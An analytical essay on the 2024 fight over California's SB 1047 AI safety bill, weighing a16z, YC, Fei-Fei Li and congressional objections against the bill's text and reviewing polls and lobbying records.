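When the price of a chip-hour halves, the bill no longer covers a new model trained with just over 10^26 operations, because training it no longer costs $100 million. Below about $1.44 a chip-hour, only the cost test matters for new models, and the computing power needed to meet it rises as the price falls. Committee staff noticed the same effect and worried that the legislature would have to change the cost test if 10^26 operations became cheap and models of that size turned out to be dangerous.

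a16z's argument did hold for fine-tuning, because under the June and July texts a fine-tune above the threshold stayed covered however cheap it became. But even at half the illustrative price, a startup would have had to spend $21 million on computing to fine-tune a single model before it took on the duties.

The growth of AI training budgets is a better argument for a16z than falling prices. A startup that trains a new model with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold, would spend about $1.4 million on the run. Suppose its computing power then grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate a16z cited, while the price of computing halves every two years, a loose reading of Moore's Law, which a16z also cited. The startup would reach 10^26 operations after 3.3 years, but the run would cost only about $45 million by then, so the bill would not apply. The cost would pass $100 million after about four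 years, when the startup would be spending 72 times as much on a single run as it did at the start. Some startups do grow like that, and a few of a16z's might have. Such a company would be buying as much computing as the big AI developers did in 2024, and could presumably afford to write a safety protocol.

a16z's evidence for its forecast also rested on a misreading. It pointed out that at least three existing models had passed 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none 16 months earlier, and predicted that the number covered would at least triple within a year. But that threshold applied only to the fine-tuning of a covered model. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained these three models from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26, and a16z named no model that had passed it.

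a16z also compared the bill to 1990s US export limits on computers above a certain speed, observing that those limits would catch a modern smartphone. Unlike the bill, they had no cost test to offset technical progress. In the June interview, a16z's interviewer claimed that an Apple Macintosh G4 was powerful enough to be a national security threat under SB 1047's parameters. He described the bill's threshold as a speed, but it was a total number of operations. A G4 managed around a billion operations a second and would have needed some three billion years to reach the threshold of 10^26.

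Engine (2024), an advocacy group for startups, made a more careful case in a letter of 6 August. It accepted that the amended thresholds were an improvement, but expected regulators to keep adjusting them in ways that startups could not predict. Its main concern was indirect harm to startups, which would have fewer models to choose from and would pay more for them if the bill discouraged companies from developing models. The cost test does not address that argument, which depends on how the large developers would have reacted.

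### Whether the bill created new liability

YC and a16z both warned about liability, and Wiener replied that developers already faced more liability than his bill would add. Under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, anyone a model harms can sue its developer, however small the model. Wiener wrote that his bill let only the Attorney General sue, and only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

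The last condition was not in the June text, so the bill was stronger than Wiener described. According to the committee's summary, the Attorney General could seek a court order against a developer in response to actual harm or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". He could also recover a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and up to 30 percent for later violations. Counting only computing costs, the limits for a $139 million training run would be about $14 million and $42 million.

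a16z was therefore right that the bill created new liability. It was less convincing about existing law. The firm argued that contracts between software companies and their users usually limit negligence claims, and quoted a California ruling that bars such claims for "pure economic loss". But critical harm mostly meant mass deaths and wrecked infrastructure. A person whom a cyberattack injures has lost more than money, and has probably never signed a contract with the model's developer.

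The firm also feared that competitors could obtain confidential safety documents through public records requests. The bill's final text exempted the protocol and the audit report from disclosure.

### The shutdown duty and open-weight models

YC's signatories argued that the bill's "kill switch" and safety tests could act as a ban on open-source AI. Wiener replied that the shutdown requirement applied only to models under the developer's control, and that he had recently amended the bill to make this "crystal clear". a16z said he was wrong, because the bill applied that limit to derivatives but not to covered models themselves.

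a16z had read the sentence correctly. The June definition of a full shutdown listed the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The words about control appeared only in the third item. But another definition undoes most of the damage. The bill counted "an unmodified copy of a covered model" as a derivative, so a copy that someone had downloaded fell under the third item, and its original developer did not have to be able to stop it. Read together, the clauses support Wiener. Still, nobody should have to combine two definitions to find the answer to the most disputed question about the bill. The final text limited the second item to a covered model "controlled by a developer".

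The founders had more reason for concern about the earlier wording. Under the 5 June text, a shutdown had to stop copies on computers belonging to the developer or to "a person that operates a computing cluster", which might include a cloud company whose customers were running a downloaded model. The text made an exception for models whose licenses were not granted "on a discretionary basis", meaning roughly that anyone could use the model on the same standard terms. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explained that Wiener had added the exception to answer the open-source objection. The California Chamber of Commerce reasonably found it hard to interpret.

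a16z's other objections to the duty were weaker. It argued that developers would have to put a kill switch in every model, because they could not know before training whether a model would be covered. But the two tests were the amount of computing and its price, and a company about to spend $100 million on a training run has a budget for it. The firm also compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which hackers can exploit. The committee had rewritten the definition so that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model. It could comply by being able to turn off its own machines, and the model that other people downloaded would contain no switch.

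The safety protocol was the real difficulty for open-weight developers. It had to give reasonable assurance that neither a covered model nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Those derivatives included versions that other people had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost $42 million at the illustrative price. The committee's staff wrote of this obligation, "It is not clear that this is possible."

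That admission is the best support for YC's claim, but it doesn't concern the kill switch. Midha was more accurate when he objected that developers would be responsible for models that other people had fine-tuned, but he was wrong to say this applied to "any misuse", because the bill covered only catastrophic harm and excluded harm from information that was already publicly accessible. Whether the duty amounted to a ban would have depended on the models. A developer could still publish one that remained reasonably safe after extensive fine-tuning. If nobody could show that about the most capable models, the bill would have stopped their release, which its supporters would have wanted if the danger was real.

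Wiener also pointed to the bill's advisory committee on open-source AI and to the seat reserved for the open-source community on the Board of Frontier Models. a16z correctly replied that neither exempted open-weight developers from any of the bill's requirements. It also claimed that the committee's guidelines could only add to developers' burdens, but this assumed that the committee would give bad advice.

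### Leaving California

YC's signatories told legislators that "non-Californian companies will be free from this burden as written," which they thought would create "a massive incentive" to move. Wiener replied that the bill, like the state's privacy law, applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. A developer could avoid the bill only by giving up the California market, one of the largest in the world.

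a16z looked for that rule in the bill and could not find it. Nothing required a developer to do business in California, sell to Californians or have any other connection with the state. The definitions of "developer" and "person" support a16z here, both in June and in the final text. California's privacy law does contain the phrase that Wiener relied on, because it defines a regulated business as one that does business in the state. His own bill's definitions had no equivalent.

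a16z concluded from this gap that a developer could avoid the bill by moving, while Wiener concluded that moving the head office would achieve little. California courts presume that a state law does not apply outside the state unless the legislature makes clear that it should. Even so, a16z seems only partly right. A company in Texas that sold a covered model to Californians would have been acting in California, so the state could plausibly have enforced the rules about release. It would have had more trouble enforcing the pre-training duties if the company did all of its training elsewhere. Wiener was therefore probably right about moving the head office, but the bill's text made this less certain than he claimed.

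a16z also made a constitutional argument that sat awkwardly with this one. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can strike down a state law that burdens trade between states far more than it benefits the state itself. a16z said the burdens of SB 1047 were "tremendous" and its benefits "essentially nil". Lawyers often plead alternatives, but a bill that developers could escape by leaving would not burden the rest of the country very much.

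a16z cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court case, to show that the doctrine still applied. Most of the justices endorsed weighing burdens against benefits in some cases, but California won. The Court let the state ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pork Californians ate came from other states. The case supports Wiener's theory, that a state can set conditions for selling in its market, more than it supports a16z's. A court might still have treated AI differently, and a16z was right to expect a lawsuit. Its claim that the bill had no benefits depended on its view that existing criminal law was enough, which a judge could have rejected.

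Neither side had good evidence about whether companies would leave California over the bill. a16z noted that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, and that companies such as Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Tesla had moved their headquarters to Texas, but those losses and moves had many causes. Wiener recalled earlier predictions that Miami and Austin would replace San Francisco, and said they "are not a thing". Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) quoted opponents as saying that California relied so heavily on taxing capital gains that losing even a few AI startups could hurt its budget.

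a16z's most relevant example was from Europe, where Apple and Meta had just announced that they would hold back some AI products because of European Union rules. But those were American companies, and being based in America had not put them beyond the reach of European law. The example suggests that developers might have withheld products from Californians. It gives little reason to think they would have moved their offices.

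### Vague wording

YC's signatories thought courts could apply the bill to "even pedestrian software", and said Google's search algorithm might count as a "frontier model". Wiener pointed out that the bill regulated "covered models" and did not use the term "frontier model" to define its scope. a16z took up the argument by criticizing the bill's definition of artificial intelligence, which relied on words such as "outputs", "influence" and "environments" that the bill did not define.

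That definition was broad enough to include much ordinary software. As Wiener argued, this hardly mattered, because software also had to meet the computing and cost tests before any duty applied. He wrote in his letter that both houses had agreed on the definition in consultation with European officials, to keep it in line with the EU's.

The June text also resolved most of Midha's questions about the $100 million test. He had asked whether the figure included salaries and data, but the test counted only the cost of computing power, based on the developer's reasonable assessment of average market prices for cloud computing when training began. The law firm Orrick (2024) quoted the same formula from the July version. Midha's question about earlier training runs was harder to answer because the text had no rule for counting a run that a developer had abandoned and restarted.

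a16z was on firmer ground with "reasonable assurance". The bill explained only that the phrase "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", which rules out the strictest reading and does not indicate how much less would do. The developer had to give this assurance about an "unreasonable risk", so it had to apply one undefined standard to another. American law uses the word "reasonable" constantly, and courts manage. But a judge deciding whether a surgeon acted reasonably can ask other surgeons, while in 2024 AI developers had few agreed tests for dangerous abilities. a16z made this point too, noting that auditors would have no standard measures to use.

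The firm added that a law can be unconstitutional if it is too vague for people to know what it forbids, especially if it carries criminal penalties. The perjury clause was the part of the bill most vulnerable to a challenge on those grounds.

Midha had exaggerated the same standard in June, when he claimed that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for any of the listed harms. He called this an impossible standard. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, a polemic against a16z's campaign, replied that the bill "only ever asked for 'reasonable assurance'". That was true of the bill's text when a16z published the interview, but not of earlier drafts. LegiPlex's comparison of versions shows that until 5 June a developer who wanted the exemption had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Midha's complaint overstated that older rule and was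 two weeks out of date.

The vagueness sometimes helped developers. Committee staff found several loopholes in the 5 June text. A developer that bought its own computing cluster might have escaped the bill's requirements, because the definition of "developer" excluded computing clusters. A company could have copied its model to other machines and claimed that the copy was a derivative, exempt from most of the duties. Developers also had to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, which staff thought might mean only that they had to try not to. The 20 June version fixed all of these problems, but some gaps remained. In July, Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin’* (2024) noted that the ban on releasing dangerous models did not mention private use, so it was unclear what a company could do with one it kept in-house.

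## Academics, polls and members of Congress

On 6 August 2024, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published an op-ed against SB 1047 in Fortune. Within two weeks, nine California Democrats in Congress had also publicly opposed the bill. Legislators could discount a16z's objections because it was an investor, but Li was a famous scientist and the members of Congress belonged to Wiener's own party. Lovely argued that a16z's misleading claims had been "laundered through other, more reputable people". This is plausible for some of the claims, but the members of Congress also made arguments that the investors had not emphasized, including at least one that the investors would have disliked.

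### Li's op-ed and World Labs

Li co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute and created ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures that helped start the modern AI boom. The press often calls her the "godmother of AI". In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) predicted that the bill would harm developers, open-source software and universities.

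She wrote that the bill would make a model's original developer liable for other people's misuse of it, although no developer could predict every use. She also thought a "kill switch" would make programmers reluctant to build on downloaded models, for fear that the models would be deleted. She warned that students and academic researchers would lose access to the open-weight models they study. She added that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes, and offered to work with Wiener on a better law.

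The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, answered Li's op-ed point by point in *Dear Fei-Fei*. He wrote that developers would not have had to predict every use, only to take reasonable precautions against a short list of catastrophes. Li's op-ed does not mention that limit. The largest companies had already promised to take many of these precautions voluntarily. Li's fear about deleted programs was also misplaced, since the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control.

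Li drew more on her own experience in her argument about universities. She conceded that academic models were below the bill's threshold, but said they might cross it if the government invested far more in public research. To cross it, a university would have had to spend over $100 million on computing for a single model. The bill was more likely to harm academics indirectly, if companies such as Meta stopped publishing models that academics use. Li also complained that universities had too little computing power, but didn't mention that the bill would have created CalCompute to give them more.

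Li, too, had an interest in the startup economy, as the founder of World Labs, an AI company that had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Lovely reported that a16z was one of its investors and criticized Li for not disclosing this in the op-ed. The op-ed doesn't mention World Labs, and its author note describes her only as a computer scientist widely credited as the "Godmother of AI".

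Lovely's criticism was fair. Li had warned that the bill would hurt "little tech", and readers would have wanted to know that she ran a startup and that one of its investors was leading the campaign against the bill. World Labs was closer to being covered by the bill than most of the companies that signed YC's letter, although a $100 million training run would have used more than two-fifths of the money it had raised.

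The omission affected how others described her. Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign policy think tank, cited Li as its example of disagreement from "civil society and the public sector". She worked at a university, but that description left out her company.

None of this shows that a16z asked Li to write the op-ed or helped her with it. She used two of the campaign's favorite terms, "little tech" and "kill switch", but by August anyone following the debate would have known both. She also discussed the harm to universities at length, which was not one of the investors' main arguments, and she left out YC's most alarming claim, the one about jail.

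### Experts on both sides

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who had spoken at YC's July event, also opposed the bill. He told Fortune there were sensible proposals for regulating AI, but "unfortunately SB-1047 is not one of them." Ng runs AI Fund, which starts and invests in AI companies, so he too had an interest in startups.

Mozilla, the nonprofit-owned developer of the Firefox browser, had less in common with the investors. Its president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024) that a developer could run all the proper safety tests and still be liable if someone else modified its model and caused harm. He compared this to telling people never to produce raw materials that could go into something dangerous. Surman wanted California to regulate AI, and was concerned about nonprofits and universities as well as companies. His objection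 was close to Midha's, but he did not share Midha's view that models should carry no liability.

The best-known scientists who supported the bill were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. On 7 August they joined Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig in writing to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it would not require a license or the government's permission to train a model. Nine days after Li's article, Bengio also argued in Fortune (2024) that the bill was technically sound and would encourage safety research.

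Hinton and Bengio were mostly worried about what the next generation of models might be able to do, while Li and Surman were mostly worried about how the law would affect people who share and modify models. Someone could accept both concerns and still have to decide which was larger. That depends partly on questions outside the study of neural networks, such as how Meta's lawyers would respond to the law.

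AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies regional economies, particularly Silicon Valley's, was probably the most relevant expert on the claim that companies would leave California. Encode Justice, which sponsored the bill, quoted her as saying that a small compliance burden would not drive the industry away and that balanced rules would strengthen the region's advantage.

### Lofgren, Khanna and the House letter

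Zoe Lofgren represents San Jose and was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which oversees AI research. She wrote to Wiener on 7 August, the day after Li's op-ed appeared. In extracts quoted in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*, she argued that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the tests and standards the bill relied on were not ready. She also objected to the shutdown requirement and predicted that companies would leave the state.

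Wiener replied on 11 August that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns. *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) answers her complaint that the bill neglected present harms. It lists nine other AI bills then before the legislature, on subjects such as deepfakes and discrimination. Wiener explained that Congress often puts many proposals into one package, while the California legislature usually considers them one at a time. He conceded that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, had not issued its final guidance. But it had published a detailed draft, and he argued that legislators who waited for complete standards would never pass anything.

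In a statement on 13 August, Ro Khanna, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, agreed "wholeheartedly" that AI needed legislation. But he feared the bill would be "ineffective, punishing of individual entrepreneurs and small businesses", as SiliconANGLE's *California advances AI regulation bill amid Silicon Valley concerns* (2024) quoted him. This was the investors' argument about startups, with the same weakness. Khanna also had concerns of his own, and wanted rules to protect workers and to deal with misinformation and growing inequality.

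Two days later Lofgren and Khanna joined six colleagues in asking Newsom to veto the bill, which the Assembly had not yet passed. The six were Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. The eight admitted it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on a state bill. They also raised a privacy concern, arguing that a developer could not certify how people would use its model without undermining its users' rights, presumably because it would have to monitor them.

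The letter seems to have come largely from Lofgren. She had told Wiener that the bill addressed "hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks like misinformation", and the passage Roll Call quoted from the joint letter contains the same words. The eight signatures therefore show that seven other members were willing to endorse her position, but not that eight offices studied the bill separately and reached the same conclusion.

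The members also claimed that the bill would make companies follow NIST guidance that did not exist. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice wrote that the bill did not require companies to follow the guidance, and that NIST had released it in July. His second point was premature, because the July document was the draft Wiener had described to Lofgren.

The Assembly's appropriations committee amended the bill on the day of the joint letter, which made some of the members' criticism out of date. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again on 19 August, this time to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, and attached a memo from committee staff about the new text. They welcomed the amendments, particularly the new public reporting requirements, and supported CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, but they still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill.

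The members made their fullest case in their second letter. To prevent biological or chemical attacks, they wanted federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons. They pointed out that a model published in another state would still reach California through the internet. They also thought AI was a national matter, and noted that they had often defended California's laws, including its privacy law, against attempts in Congress to override them. The argument about physical tools is reasonable for biological and chemical weapons, but it does not apply to cyberattacks, which the bill also covered.

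### What the politicians shared with the investors

The table compares the main arguments of the investors, Li and the House members other than Pelosi.

| Argument | Investors | Li | House members |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shutdown duty would reach open-source models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Startups would suffer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developers would leave or avoid California | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safety tests and standards are not ready | Yes | No | Yes |
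| China could take the lead | Yes | No | Yes |
| University research would suffer | Not a main claim | Yes | Not a main claim |
| The bill neglects deepfakes and other present harms | Not a main claim | Yes | Yes |
| Congress should act instead | Not a main claim | No | Yes |

Most of the overlap is weak evidence of copying. Politicians from Silicon Valley usually worry about startups and jobs, and any critic of a technology bill in 2024 was likely to mention China. A shared mistake would be better evidence, because people who read a text independently are less likely to make the same mistake. Li, Lofgren and a16z all described the shutdown duty as broader than it was. But the July text was confusing on this point, so Lofgren's staff could have made that error on their own. Wiener's reply to Lofgren doesn't mention the claim about jail, so she probably hadn't made it.

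The members' complaint about deepfakes and misinformation is closer to Li's op-ed than to the investors' letters. But Lofgren sent her letter only a day after the op-ed appeared, and she included environmental damage and lost jobs, which Li had not mentioned. The complaint was also common among academics who study AI's social effects. Lofgren and Eshoo cited one of them, the linguist Emily Bender, who had testified to the Science Committee in October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced the bill.

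Their other references also suggest that they drew on sources other than the investors. They cited a paper by Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe to show disagreement about what AI safety means, and another arguing that the sudden new abilities some researchers had seen in language models resulted from how those abilities were measured. They cited a 2023 statement organized by Mozilla to support the benefits of openness. Neither Li nor a16z appears in the references.

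Lofgren and Eshoo worried that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies would gain influence over their regulators, a concern close to the investors' charge of regulatory capture. But the two members concluded that legislators should find ways for small firms to meet "the same requirements as large firms", whereas the investors wanted small firms to have fewer duties.

### Whether investors were behind the letter

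A San Francisco Chronicle report, republished as GovTech's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, said the arguments of members of Congress who opposed the bill "appear to echo" those of Meta and of venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen. Gandhi said much the same, but allowed that the echo might be unintentional. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, went further, writing that AI's proponents had "rallied" Lofgren, Khanna and Pelosi against the bill. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece published after the veto, claimed that a16z "appears to have the ear of Lofgren" and noted that Google was a major donor to her, Eshoo and Khanna.

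None of these accounts describes a16z and the members meeting, exchanging messages or sharing a draft. The best evidence of contact comes from Lofgren and Eshoo, who told Rivas that their staff "constantly communicate" with outside experts on AI risk. They listed people in venture capital among these experts, along with academics, civil society groups, open-source developers, industry and federal agencies.

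Investors therefore had a way to put their case to Lofgren's advisers, and some of them probably used it. But Lofgren and Eshoo credited the committee's own staff of scientists, engineers and lawyers for much of their analysis, and said the committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus. Most likely, Lofgren was already skeptical of rules based on catastrophic risk, and what her staff heard from investors and open-source developers probably reinforced this. She might have opposed the bill even if a16z had stayed silent, but it is less clear that she would have written three letters about a state bill that nobody was campaigning against.

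After the veto, Lofgren repeated in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that AI rules should be based on empirical data and come from the federal government. She also had better access to the governor than most founders did. A photograph in Roll Call shows her sitting with Newsom at the Democratic convention, a few days after the joint letter.

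### Pelosi's statement

Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, followed the eight members with her own statement. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and said "many of us in Congress" shared this view. The copy of her statement on Longterm Wiki links to Lofgren's letter to Wiener and the joint letter to Newsom. Pelosi also relied on Li, whom she called "California's top AI academic and researcher". Transformer complained that she had ignored the many experts who endorsed the bill, including Hinton and Bengio.

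Part of Pelosi's statement may have come from a business lobby. The day after Li's op-ed, the California Chamber of Commerce published a summary, *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, which combined phrases from different parts of the op-ed into a warning about "significant unintended consequences that will stifle innovation". Pelosi's sentence about Li's warning is very close to this. Her staff may have worked from the summary, or somebody may have sent it to them. The Chamber had its own members' interests to defend, so the similarity does not point to a16z in particular.

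Pelosi's evidence was therefore largely Li's op-ed and the letters led by Lofgren. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, quoted a critic's claim on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the joint letter had also prominently cited Li. Roll Call and the Chronicle mentioned no such citation in their reports on the letter, and the longer letter of 19 August has none.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce then cited both Lofgren's letter and Khanna's statement when it wrote to Newsom, and OpenAI cited the members of Congress in its own letter. Counting Li, Lofgren, the eight members, Pelosi and the companies as separate authorities would have overstated how many people had examined the bill.

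Pelosi may also have had a personal reason to oppose Wiener. He was known to be interested in her San Francisco seat in Congress, and might have had to run against her daughter Christine, as Fortune (2024) noted, citing Politico. Alexander, who relied on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, wrote that insiders believed Pelosi was running a "shadow campaign" against Wiener. A well-known safety law would have helped him in a race for Congress.

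Pelosi kept objecting after the Assembly passed the bill, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*. A family rivalry with Wiener might have made her welcome a chance to hurt him, but it would not explain why eight other members had already taken the same position. Alexander also offered what he called a "boring explanation", that she represented San Francisco and had many friends and donors who invested in technology. She could have had both reasons, and nobody has published evidence that would show whether she did.

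### What the polls measured

Gandhi told Pelosi and the eight members that they were defying their own constituents, because 77 percent of likely California voters supported SB 1047. One of the bill's sponsors had produced that figure. According to Wikipedia's article on the bill, the poll question was narrower and concerned a proposal to make companies test AI models for safety risks. Few people will object to safety testing if nobody mentions what it might cost. A person could also favor testing but dislike this bill's shutdown duty, its penalties or its effect on open-weight models.

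The bill's opponents released their own poll, which supporters attacked as loaded. Alexander parodied its question as asking whether people supported a "HORRIBLE BILL" that would devastate innovation and create a giant bureaucracy. The complaint was that the pollster had described the opponents' predictions to respondents as if they were features of the bill.

Most Californians had probably never heard of SB 1047 before a pollster called, so they had to rely almost entirely on the description in the question. Mentioning only tests against disasters amounts to asking people whether they want fewer disasters, and mentioning only officials, fines and departing companies amounts to asking whether they want a weaker economy. Each side could get the majority it wanted by leaving out the other side's arguments.

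People from both sides then agreed on a question that they considered fair. Alexander reported that, with that wording, Californians supported the bill by 62 to 25 percent. Among those who took a side, about 71 percent were in favor. This poll is the most credible of the three because neither side could include a description that the other thought was false. The wording probably explains some of the 15-point gap between this result and the sponsor's 77 percent, but the two polls may also have differed in timing and sample.

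The joint poll still measured how people reacted to a short summary, not how strongly they felt. Very few people choose a member of Congress because of a state AI bill, so Lofgren and her colleagues risked little by opposing it. The statewide result also did not prove Gandhi's point about their constituents, since voters in San Jose might have felt differently from voters in Fresno. But Alexander reported strong support among Democrats and tech workers, and Silicon Valley's districts have plenty of both.

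## Lobbyists, donors and money

Opponents of SB 1047 also worked out of public view, through paid lobbyists and through donors who knew Governor Newsom. They hired prominent lobbying firms, some run by people with ties to him, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), a Politico article by Jeremy B. White and Lara Korte. The article did not name the firms or their clients. California's public disclosures show who hired which lobbyist, but not how much a client spent on a single bill.

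### What California makes lobbyists disclose

Lobbyists, lobbying firms and the organizations that employ them must file quarterly reports with California's Secretary of State. The reports list the sources and amounts of lobbying payments and the bills and agencies involved, according to *The Lobbying Directory 2023-2024* (California Secretary of State, 2023).

An employer lists all the bills it lobbied on together and doesn't report how much it spent on each. Suppose a company pays a lobbying firm $60,000 in a quarter and lists 30 bills. Its report would look the same whether it spent $2,000 on each bill or nearly all the money on one.

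The rules also don't cover a good deal of persuasion. The directory defines a lobbyist, roughly, as someone who is paid to communicate directly with officials to influence their decisions. An investor who phones the governor on his own behalf isn't paid for the call, so he generally doesn't have to register or report it.

The reports also come late. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* noted that, in a later session, the figures for July to September, when lobbying probably peaks, were not yet public as the bills neared a decision. In 2024, those three months included every Assembly vote on SB 1047 except the first, as well as all of Newsom's time considering it.

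### The sums on record

a16z appears under its legal name, AH Capital Management, in FPPC's *Lobbyist Employers* (2023), a list from the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's political watchdog. But registration does not show that a firm lobbied on AI. California also makes employees of investment firms register if they seek money from the state's pension funds. Mathews (2023), in *A surprising number of lobbyists are pulling strings for Silicon Valley*, gave the example of Jen Kha, a16z's head of investor relations.

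a16z had started raising money from those funds shortly before Wiener introduced the bill. In December 2023, *Andreessen Horowitz is adding major California pension funds to its LP base*, also by Mathews, reported that the firm had secured $400 million from CalPERS, which pays the pensions of state employees. Lobbying records showed that it was also pursuing CalSTRS, the teachers' fund. Even an exact total for a16z's lobbying in 2024 could therefore include the cost of courting pension managers.

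White and Korte gave no figure for what a16z, YC or NVCA paid lobbyists in California, and neither did Transformer in its opinion piece on the veto. a16z's spending on federal lobbying rose from $950,000 in 2023 to $1.8 million in 2024, according to *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out* (Alamalhodaei, 2025). The firm was expanding its political work, but its federal spending is weak evidence about its campaign against a state bill.

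Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying in California on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies from January to June 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. LAist reported that Google averaged about $261,000 a quarter, which leaves a little over $250,000 for Facebook for the six months. The companies probably cared more about SB 1047 than about most of the other policies, but the total doesn't show how much they spent on it.

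Google then reported $10.7 million in lobbying spending for July through September, about 41 times its quarterly average for the first half of the year. LAist connected the surge with a separate fight over whether Google would have to pay news outlets for publishing their content, so the total is not a measure of spending against SB 1047. Legislators shelved that proposal in favor of a deal under which Google and the state were expected to spend $250 million over five years on journalism and AI research.

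Adding up all the opponents' reports would count some of the money twice, because when a company pays a trade group to lobby for it, both have to report the payment. LAist gave the example of $7 million that Google paid to the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Trade groups can also lobby on many bills with far less money. Tech Policy Press found that Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 1047, and TechNet each reported nearly $200,000 for lobbying the California legislature in the first half of 2025, when both were working on numerous bills.

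Counting the organizations that took a position gives a better idea of how broad the opposition was. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a Senate analysis of the bill, according to Pluribus News. But this count gives a statewide business federation the same weight as a small company, and the investors had worked hard to recruit small companies.

### NVCA's letters

The investors' letters are the clearest evidence of direct contact with officials. NVCA sent one on 6 August to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, nine days before the committee voted on the bill.

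NVCA told Wicks that more than 4,200 AI startups in California had raised $159 billion in venture capital since 2020. These figures were good evidence of the industry's importance to the state, but they also show that the bill was likely to cover few startups. The average startup had raised about $38 million for all purposes over more than four years, well short of the bill's $100 million threshold for a single new model. The typical startup had presumably raised much less, since a few very large companies receive a big share of AI investment.

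NVCA was also criticizing an old draft. It objected that developers would have to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, a test Wiener had removed two months earlier. It said developers would have to certify that a model was "entirely free of potential hazards", but the bill required reasonable assurance. It listed the "kill switch", a safeguard, among the penalties for breaking the law. It described the fines correctly.

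These mistakes made the letter a poor guide to the bill, but Wicks's committee was mainly responsible for examining costs. NVCA warned her, as opponents usually did, that California would lose capital gains taxes, and pointed out that the state already had a budget deficit. NVCA wanted the state to concentrate on "specific high-risk applications" of AI, and preferred uniform national rules.

Wiener had removed the perjury clause by the time NVCA wrote to Newsom on 12 September, and NVCA did not mention prison in this second letter. It spent much of the letter explaining that venture capital investors take board seats and support companies that may lose money for years. It also argued that the bill would hold back businesses whose AI could protect Californians against dangerous models from elsewhere. NVCA offered no replacement text in either letter.

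### Jason Kinney and Axiom Advisors

a16z hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, according to Lovely. Transformer identified him as Jason Kinney, but did not say what a16z paid him or whether he discussed SB 1047 with the governor. White and Korte's remark about lobbying firms with ties to Newsom fits this claim without confirming it. Kinney's firm, Axiom Advisors, is in FPPC's *Lobbying Firms* (2023), which gives registration numbers and not clients.

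Kinney's closeness to Newsom is much better documented. They met in 2002, when Kinney was chief speechwriter for then-Governor Gray Davis. The 2020 Los Angeles Times article *Newsom’s friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* described Kinney as a strategist who wrote speeches for Newsom and helped him out of political trouble.

Kinney gave up his lobbyist registration the week Newsom was elected governor in 2018 and joined the transition team, according to KQED's *As the Revolving Door Turns, a Capitol Fixer Is Poised to Ascend*. He recommended people for jobs in the new administration and helped write the inaugural speech. Three weeks after Newsom took office, Kinney registered as a lobbyist again, this time for Axiom. Capitol Weekly names Cassie Gilson and Kevin Schmidt as the firm's other founders. Axiom reported $10.9 million in lobbying income by the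 end of September 2020.

The friendship became notorious that November, when Newsom went to Kinney's 50th birthday dinner at the French Laundry, a famous restaurant in Napa Valley. At the time, he was urging Californians to avoid gatherings because of the pandemic.

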